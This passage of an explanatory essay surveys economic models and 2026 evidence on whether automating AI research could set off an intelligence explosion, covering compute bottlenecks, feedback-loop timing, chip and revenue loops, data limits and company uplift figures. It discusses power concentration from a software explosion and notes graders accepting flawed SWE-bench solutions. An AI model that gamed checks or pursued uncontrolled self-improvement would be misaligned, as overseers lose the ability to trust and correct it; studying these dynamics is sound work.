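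Like Aschenbrenner, Davidson expects automated researchers to get more out of each experiment, for example by stopping a run once the answer is clear. They can also test ideas at a thousandth of full size, which a washing-machine factory can't do, so extra thought helps them much more than it would help the factory. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather doubtful. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. He grants that a sceptic could accept the lower ceiling.

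He also replies that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on networks of a given ability. So the number of experiments would grow during a software explosion even with a fixed number of chips.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of them. Davidson thinks the past ten years count against this. The largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence about how progress would go with a fixed stock of chips, since compute was growing throughout.

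Davidson also points out that estimates covering longer periods tend to find a higher elasticity. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers until they invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. In the extreme, they could replace an experiment by working through the network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson offers this only as a toy example, and it shows little about a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, because AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more compute working through the arithmetic this way than running the experiment.

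His last reply is that developers need only one route that doesn't depend much on compute. If training experiments hold them back, they could work on scaffolds or on data instead. But the easier routes may run out, and how much a better scaffold helps depends on the model inside it.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would matter little early in an explosion and a great deal later. With 1,000 times as much labour, progress would be 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times as much labour, it would be 20 and 316 times as fast, respectively. He tentatively puts the chance of gaining five orders of magnitude of effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%. Ho's estimate of 15% for the same amount of progress falls within this range.

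### Four developers and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, compute and the rental price of chips, covering DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023), all up to 2024.

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a developer keeps its research costs as low as it can, the strength of its response to this change reveals the elasticity:

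ln(research compute ÷ headcount) = constant + σ ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimate was σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this measure labour can easily replace compute, and whether an explosion is possible depends on *r*, as in the models without experiments.

In their second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run. That number is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor *x* for how well its researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized run, *x* is 1,000. This version adds a term for training compute to the equation, and the estimate becomes σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, hiring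 more researchers without running more experiments adds nothing.

A made-up case shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, and a developer responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. This gives a σ of about 2.6. Now suppose the largest training runs also become six times as big. Each near-frontier experiment then costs three times as much, but the developer still runs as many per researcher as before, so by this measure σ is zero.

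The choice between the two versions matters a great deal. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, compute is fixed and AI does all the research, growth explodes only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that every developer in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem in a test of how developers respond to the price of those experiments. In effect, the second estimate depends on how headcount changed with prices. The ratio also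 looks very different from Epoch AI's, in which everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating compute prices, though 0.89 is not statistically significantly below 1. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and labour weak complements, with a ceiling of around 325 if the weights are equal.

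The underlying disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If experiments stay at a fixed fraction of the size of a full run, making that fraction smaller speeds up research but doesn't change whether it keeps accelerating. To avoid a bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep learning the same amount from ever smaller fractions of a full run. Scaling laws give some reason to think they could, but the Transformer is a reason for doubt, because its advantage grows with scale and small experiments would understate it.

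Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. However, they think it is unclear whether experiments need to scale this way.

### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistics on existing records will add little, and that researchers should run experiments on AI research itself. They propose three kinds:

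- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. If those with a tenth of the compute achieve nearly as much, compute is a weak bottleneck.
- Find improvements in small training runs, then test them in larger ones. If most of them carry over, a laboratory can do much of its research cheaply.
- Change the data and the algorithm separately, to learn how much of past progress came from each. If better data explains most of it, they would think a software explosion less likely, although AI could also help to improve data.

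Assigning compute budgets at random avoids the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which prices, headcount and the size of training runs all changed together. To estimate σ, experimenters would also have to vary the amount of labour, which they could do by giving the same compute budget to 10 AI agents and to 1,000. Ho and Whitfill don't expect such tests to resolve the whole debate, because checking whether an idea works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

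Gundlach and colleagues have already tested how gains change with scale, and Patel and Han have compared data with model design. In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They asked AI companies to publish detailed figures on experimental compute. Chan and colleagues also wanted more data before drawing a conclusion.

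### The time around the loop

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for results. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so each gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a gain helps only once the laboratory has built it into a working system. Ord calls the time for one pass around this feedback loop the generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker, where the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI research, each step could last months.

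Suppose each loop takes three months and squares the efficiency of the algorithms, starting from 2. Efficiency rises to 4, 16, 256 and, after a year, 65,536. This is faster than any exponential, because the factor by which efficiency grows gets larger each time. But only four loops fit into a year and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency is finite on every date. Ord shows that efficiency stays finite whenever the time per loop is fixed, no matter how much each loop adds.

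Growth toward a vertical asymptote, a date before which efficiency passes every finite level, requires infinitely many loops in a finite time. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th loop and Δ*A*ₙ is how much it adds, the condition is

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite.

The generation time therefore has to approach zero quickly. If the first loop takes 12 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the loops together take 24 weeks. If the *n*th loop takes 12/*n* weeks, the loops also shrink toward zero, but too slowly. The first ten take about 35 weeks, the first thousand take about 90, and the total has no limit. Larger gains per loop can't make up for this, and the gains don't have to grow if the loops shrink fast enough.

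A falling doubling time therefore doesn't mean that growth is approaching a vertical asymptote. In the squaring example, the doubling time heads toward zero even though every loop takes three months. The fourth loop contains eight doublings, or one every 11 days, and the fifth contains sixteen, or one every 6 days.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, improve only a small part of the system, and he expects their gains to run out if the rest of the system stays the same.

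If there is a minimum generation time and each loop improves AI by a constant factor, growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers produce. It becomes faster than exponential while AI shortens the loop, then settles into a new, much steeper exponential once the loop can't get any shorter. It levels off as the possible improvements run out. Ord points out that the absence of a vertical asymptote is not very reassuring, since AI that made research a steady ten times as fast would still produce a decade of progress each year.

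It is unclear how short the loop could become. Chan and colleagues identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most important delay, but know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow an intelligence explosion. A laboratory could train an existing model further instead of starting again, or use better algorithms to shorten its runs. But if efficiency doubles, the same chips can train either an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both.

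### How many researchers can work at once?

Jones's equation also puts no limit on how much a large enough research staff can do in a short time. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so doubling efficiency would take an hour and a half instead of eight months. In that time, the hypothetical cluster described earlier could not finish even one trial that used a thousandth of the compute of its full training run.

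In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) uses a factory that makes robots to illustrate a limit on how fast research can go. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them all at the same time.

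One limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel is that experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. In training, each adjustment to a model's weights starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but to shorten each experiment it eventually needs faster chips or a better method.

The other is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they pursue different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model can share code and records immediately and need no years of education. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large, one-time increase in how many can work together. But the copies also share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.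 Developers could eventually train AI teams to think in more varied ways than human teams do.

The outcome in his model depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit has no effect, and *r* decides whether there is an explosion.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the algorithms that researchers are working on, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
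- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep raising it.

On this view, an *r* above 1 is necessary for a software explosion but no longer sufficient. Trammell thinks progress has usually been limited by a shortage of researchers, not of ways to use them, so past data can't show what would be sufficient. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion of some kind, and sees the limit on using researchers mainly as a reason to distrust forecasts of its timing. His model concerns the number of researchers, so it doesn't rule out AI systems speeding up research by becoming better at it.

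Trammell suggests measuring the limits of parallel research by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as making training more efficient in NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Fixing the period would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Experimenters could see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Because small models train quickly, they would learn more about coordination than about the delays when a laboratory waits months for a full-sized training run.

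## What if chips, money and data grow as well?

Developers buy more chips every year, although self-sustaining acceleration is easier to analyse if the stock of chips is assumed to be fixed. More capable AI could add to this growth by designing better chips, helping to build and run chip factories, and earning money for more chips, researchers and data. This would ease the shortage of compute for experiments, but it would take longer than changing an algorithm because somebody has to manufacture the chips, install them and supply them with power.

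### Three slower loops

In the chip-design loop, AI helps engineers design a chip that does more calculations per second or per unit of electricity. The same AI then runs faster on the new chip and can help with the next design. AlphaEvolve's small change to a circuit for a future Google chip was an early step of this kind. A developer benefits from a new design only after a factory has made the chips, and processing a silicon wafer into chips takes months.

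The chip-production loop works even if designs never improve. AI and robots would help build chip factories, their machinery and the power stations that supply them, and the extra chips would run more AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the number of AI chips made each year is doubling roughly annually. At that rate, if the world could run 270 million AI workers one year, it could run 540 million the next, with twice as much compute for training them.

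In the revenue loop, earnings from AI work pay for this growth. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, does the work of an office worker, and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, the profit from one chip would pay to run nine others. But the price of such work would probably fall as AI workers multiplied, which would weaken the loop unless customers found much more work worth paying for.

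The times in this table are rough, and they assume that people still do most of the building.

| Loop | One turn | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Find a better method, test it and put it to use | Minutes for a scaffold, months for a new model |
| Chip design | Design a chip, manufacture it and install it | One to three years |
| Chip production | Build and equip a factory, then make chips | Three to five years |
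| Revenue | Sell AI services, raise money, buy chips and install them | Months if chips and a building with enough power are available, otherwise one to three years |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) classifies explosions by the feedback loops that drive them. A software intelligence explosion needs only better algorithms, an "AI-technology" explosion also uses better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion adds chip production. The explosions that involve hardware would start more gradually, but Forethought argues that they could still become very fast, and could happen even if software alone never produced an explosion. Factories that take four years to build today might take much less time if AI and robots did the work.

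The type of explosion also affects who gains power. A software explosion could take place inside one company's data centers, so it would tend to concentrate power in that company or its country. A full-stack explosion would need factories, mines and power stations, and Forethought expects it to spread power across many countries and industries. Power could still become concentrated, because some steps in the supply chain depend on very few companies. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest details on advanced chips, and a government that controlled such a step could gain a great deal of power.

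### How weak loops add up

All these loops would run at the same time and can reinforce one another, so growth can keep accelerating even if each loop would fade on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software helps chip designers, for example, and better chips help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes faster than exponential when these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

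Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. Companies could complete only one or two rounds of factory building in that time, so much of the real growth would have to come from software and from factories they had already planned.

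Cunningham and colleagues give a simplified version of the condition, with three channels whose strengths add up. The strength of a channel is how much further growth in AI capabilities each 1% of growth eventually brings back through it. Suppose the strengths are:

- 0.6 through algorithms, because more capable AI finds better algorithms;
- 0.3 through training compute and data, which a developer buys with the extra money it earns from more capable AI;
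- 0.2 through experimental and inference compute, which the developer buys with the same money and uses to find better algorithms.

These numbers are only an illustration. The 0.3 could arise if 1% more training compute and data makes AI 0.6% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable raises a developer's income by 0.5%, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Suppose also that a growing human research staff would raise capabilities by 2% a year without any feedback. With the first channel alone, growth settles at 2% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 5% a year. With the first two, it settles at 20%. With all three, the strengths sum to 1.1, so growth never settles and keeps speeding up even if the human staff stops growing.

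This sum depends on several assumptions. Compute and data have to grow in proportion to income, so that a developer earning 1% more eventually has 1% more of each. If every developer tries to buy chips at once and the price rises, the money channels weaken. The formula also assumes that neither the help past discoveries give to new ones nor buying training compute and data can sustain an acceleration alone. If either could, the sum would be unnecessary. Finally, each channel's strength has to stay constant, although a shortage of one input could weaken a channel as the others grow.

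The condition also does not show how long an acceleration takes to build up. A channel that takes four years to return a gain counts as much in the sum as one that takes four weeks. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main estimate, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

### Investment in GATE

*GATE*, the 2025 model from Epoch AI that puts full automation in 2034, applies the revenue loop to the whole world economy. In the first of its three parts, investment in chips, factories and research produces effective compute. In the second, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how much work it does on them. In the third, people, AI and other capital produce the world's output, and some of that output pays for more AI.

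The model makes very rapid expansion expensive, to represent the difficulty of building factories and data centers quickly. It also lets users choose between two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over: they all move to tasks AI can't yet do, or they all leave the labour force.

Epoch AI reports that, in the model, spending on the world's supply of compute may exceed 10% of world output, roughly 50 times its level when the model came out. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI puts the model's optimal investment in AI at $25 trillion, or 50 times the size of OpenAI's Stargate data-center project. These amounts are so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value.

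The $25 trillion in *GATE* is what a benevolent planner would invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time, not a forecast of what investors will do. In the basic version, the planner knows the future, whereas real investors don't know how much compute full automation would take, or whether compute would be enough. The model has an optional setting for uncertainty, which its designers expect to lower investment. It also leaves out data. The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending could mean that the world invests far too little in AI, as Epoch AI suggests, or that investors have good reasons to doubt the model's assumptions.

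### Limits on money and electricity

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

A dollar also buys more compute over time, but the improvement is not nearly fast enough to make this growth affordable indefinitely. If compute per dollar doubles every three years, as Davidson assumed in 2023, spending has to grow about 2.6-fold a year to keep capacity growing 3.3-fold. Spending that started at about 0.2% of world output, a fiftieth of *GATE*'s 10%, would reach 10% in roughly four years and could not outgrow the economy for much longer after that. Cunningham and colleagues call this the danger that "we 'run out of GDP'", and credit the argument to forthcoming work by Halperin. For chips to keep growing at this rate, AI would have to raise world output substantially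 within a few years.

Money could run short much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending. The revenue loop therefore depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as what it earns now. When investors expect high earnings, developers can buy chips years before customers have paid for them. If investors lost confidence, those purchases could stop even if the models kept improving.

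Electricity is another limit. If each chip in the hypothetical cluster of 200,000 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster draws 300 megawatts. After growing 3.3-fold a year for three years, it would need almost 11 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce. Even if chips became twice as efficient, the cluster would still need more than 5 gigawatts. Companies can often buy chips faster than they can get permission for new power stations and connect them to the grid.

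Local opposition adds to the delay. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is about a sixth of the planned cost of Stargate alone, so cancellations have not yet come close to stopping the expansion.

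### Automated research or an automated economy?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped estimate *r* for computer vision, expect broad automation of the economy to matter more than automated AI research. They think progress needs many inputs that support one another, including chips, energy, data and practical experience. If only research increased, even hugely, shortages of the other inputs would soon limit progress.

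Growth theory gives this view some support. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it without automated production.

The main reply is that automated AI research could come first. Fully automated production needs better robots but, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, automated AI research does not. The resulting AI could then help to automate everything else. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues supports a compromise, since it requires full automation in software research but only a little elsewhere. Broad automation could well produce the larger economic change in the end, even if it doesn't start the acceleration.

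### Can AI improve without practice in the real world?

Data is a separate limit, because developers can't always get more of it by adding chips. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automated AI research would not quickly lead to AI that surpasses people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an AI confined to a data center to keep improving on tests without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to represent.

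He starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programming is unusually easy to practise because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took and how they turned out. Training a model on such text to run a company, he suggests, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Developers also build artificial environments for models to practise in. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness.

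Data might not become a bottleneck if better algorithms can learn from less of it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models as finding that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", which means that it lets models learn more from the same data. But better data, which Millidge credits with most of the progress, could produce the same result, and a model's success at predicting text may reveal little about how quickly it could learn a job.

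Reed's more basic reply is that efficient learning doesn't help when there are no relevant data. This is a strong point about an AI that hasn't been put to work. Once companies use the AI, however, an efficient learner needs much less experience, and its copies can share what they learn. A thousand copies that each work for one day collect almost three years of experience. That would help a lot in customer service, where results come quickly, but much less in launching a product that takes a year to succeed or fail.

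Simulation could supply some of the missing practice, but Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell whether their simulations were any good. For example, he points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that nobody can simulate a market accurately, since people reveal what they want only when they make real choices. These objections are most convincing for work whose success depends on other people, and weaker for mathematics and parts of engineering, where a proof checker or a physical model can often show whether a solution works.

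Even if Reed is right, AI research could accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The software loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become extremely good at improving algorithms, and probably at mathematics and programming, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

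The two kinds of capability might not stay separate for long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns very efficiently on the job, and use it to acquire broader skills. Reed doubts that researchers in a data center could recognise such an algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. If he is right, further progress would depend partly on businesses and governments that hold detailed records of real work. He thinks they have far more bargaining power than they realise.

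## How strong is the feedback loop in 2026?

A feedback loop that improves only narrow skills can still speed up AI research if it is strong enough. In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures that help show how strong the loop is. Some show how much research work AI does, others show how much faster researchers work with it, and a few show whether AI itself is improving faster. A high figure on one measure doesn't imply a high figure on another. For example, if coding took up a third of researchers' time and AI takes over all of it, they work at most 1.5 times as fast. Progress speeds up by less than that if their experiments have to wait for chips.

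Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to count and what to release. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It described the companies' disclosures as "patchy, voluntary releases".

### How much of the work AI does

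According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that its staff merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Neither number measures who decided what to build, since code counts as Claude's even if an engineer specified the program in detail and rejected several earlier attempts.

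A newer Anthropic index covers research as well as code. Chan and colleagues report that Claude completed 26% of research and development on its own in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the percentages may be too high, but a constant bias would not explain so steep a rise.

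OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take an experienced person several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Until June 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed job still adds a full workday to the count.

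OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents do seem to save researchers time. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for them.

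### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small network, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real speed-up in training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Google's engineers had left AlphaEvolve much less room, and its faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Comparing models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative than the multiple itself.

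Anthropic has also tested judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and showed various models the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's proposed next step with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had done badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

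In another test, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The transfer problem matters because an intelligence explosion needs small experiments to predict what will work in large models.

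Outside tests have been rarer and less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, though review by people who have worked on the question is a stricter test than an automatic score. Chan and colleagues mention a more successful case, in which an automated system produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshop standards are usually lower than those of the conference itself.

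The same split between carrying out research and judging it appears in interviews with researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on conversations with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from executing them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the hard part would be telling good ones from bad.

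Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. They differed more on how it would happen. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five.

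Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom only 14% took part, and they sought out people who had already thought about the subject. The interviews therefore help explain why researchers disagree but can't show how common each view is in the field. They also took place before most of the rise in agent use. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally. If they are right, later measurements by outsiders would cover weaker systems than those in the feedback loop.

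### How much faster researchers work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026) calculated what the figure would imply about a researcher's total output. He found that if each line of code is as useful and concise as before 2025, coding agents alone more than double that output in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and although Claude checked his mathematics, no human besides Kwa did.

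A simple formula, which is not Kwa's, shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Suppose research output is proportional to (code)^*w* × (other work)^(1 − *w*), and other work stays constant. If *w* is a third, eight times as much code doubles output. If *w* is a fifth, output rises only 1.5-fold. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output rises 1.6-fold even when *w* is a third.

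Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of technical workers with answers between 1.4 and 2 times, and an influential 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers less productive. The trend is clearly upward, but the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

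Some of the extra work is also worth less than the time it would have taken a person. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on them, so they were worth less to the company than four years of labour. The poll partly avoids this problem because it covered projects that people would have worked on anyway.

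### Is AI progress itself speeding up?

According to Anthropic, the time horizons of leading models have recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. This acceleration could be a sign of the feedback loop, but it could also come from more compute or better training methods that people devised.

The timing of another acceleration helps separate these explanations. Epoch AI believes that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, began to rise faster in early 2024. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, a year later, and even then Claude wrote almost none of the company's code, so AI's help with research can hardly have caused that change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal to look for. He concluded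 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about itself. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

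The pace of overall progress has not doubled, but it may still have increased. Anthropic has estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5 times as fast, and would much more than double if they worked 40 times as fast.

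If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, Redwood Research's guess that a fivefold uplift doubles the pace implies an exponent of 0.43, and a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If doubling takes a 40-fold uplift, the exponent is 0.19, and a fourfold uplift makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. We can't tell from the published figures whether the staff's answer of four is too high, in which case even a steep exponent would not have produced a doubling, or whether faster people add little to progress.

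OpenAI doesn't expect its overall pace to rise as fast as its measures of agent use either, partly because compute limits what researchers can test. In August 2026, for security reasons, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips ready, as one would expect if they had more ideas to test than compute to test them. The figures don't show how valuable the replacement experiments were.

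### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into a rough test for self-sustaining acceleration. The test is met if the product of three numbers is above 1.

- **The returns to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, where effort includes people, experiments and the AI systems that do research. They assumed that both grow threefold a year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
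- **The response of capability to efficiency.** Across past models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time the logarithm of training compute rises by 1. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent compute. Doubling efficiency then adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.
- **The response of research to capability.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Since there was almost no direct evidence for it, they calculated how large it would have to be: 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15%.

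The threshold follows from one pass through the loop. Doubling efficiency makes AI 4.5 points more capable. With returns of 1, the next doubling comes just as quickly only if research effort has also doubled, which requires each of those points to raise research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously. If each point adds more than that, the doublings get faster.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

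To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. That gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

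The 9% is on the high side for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure behind it very likely too high. That figure also describes people's own output, while research effort includes experiments, which AI does not make more plentiful. The 9% also combines figures for two different models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

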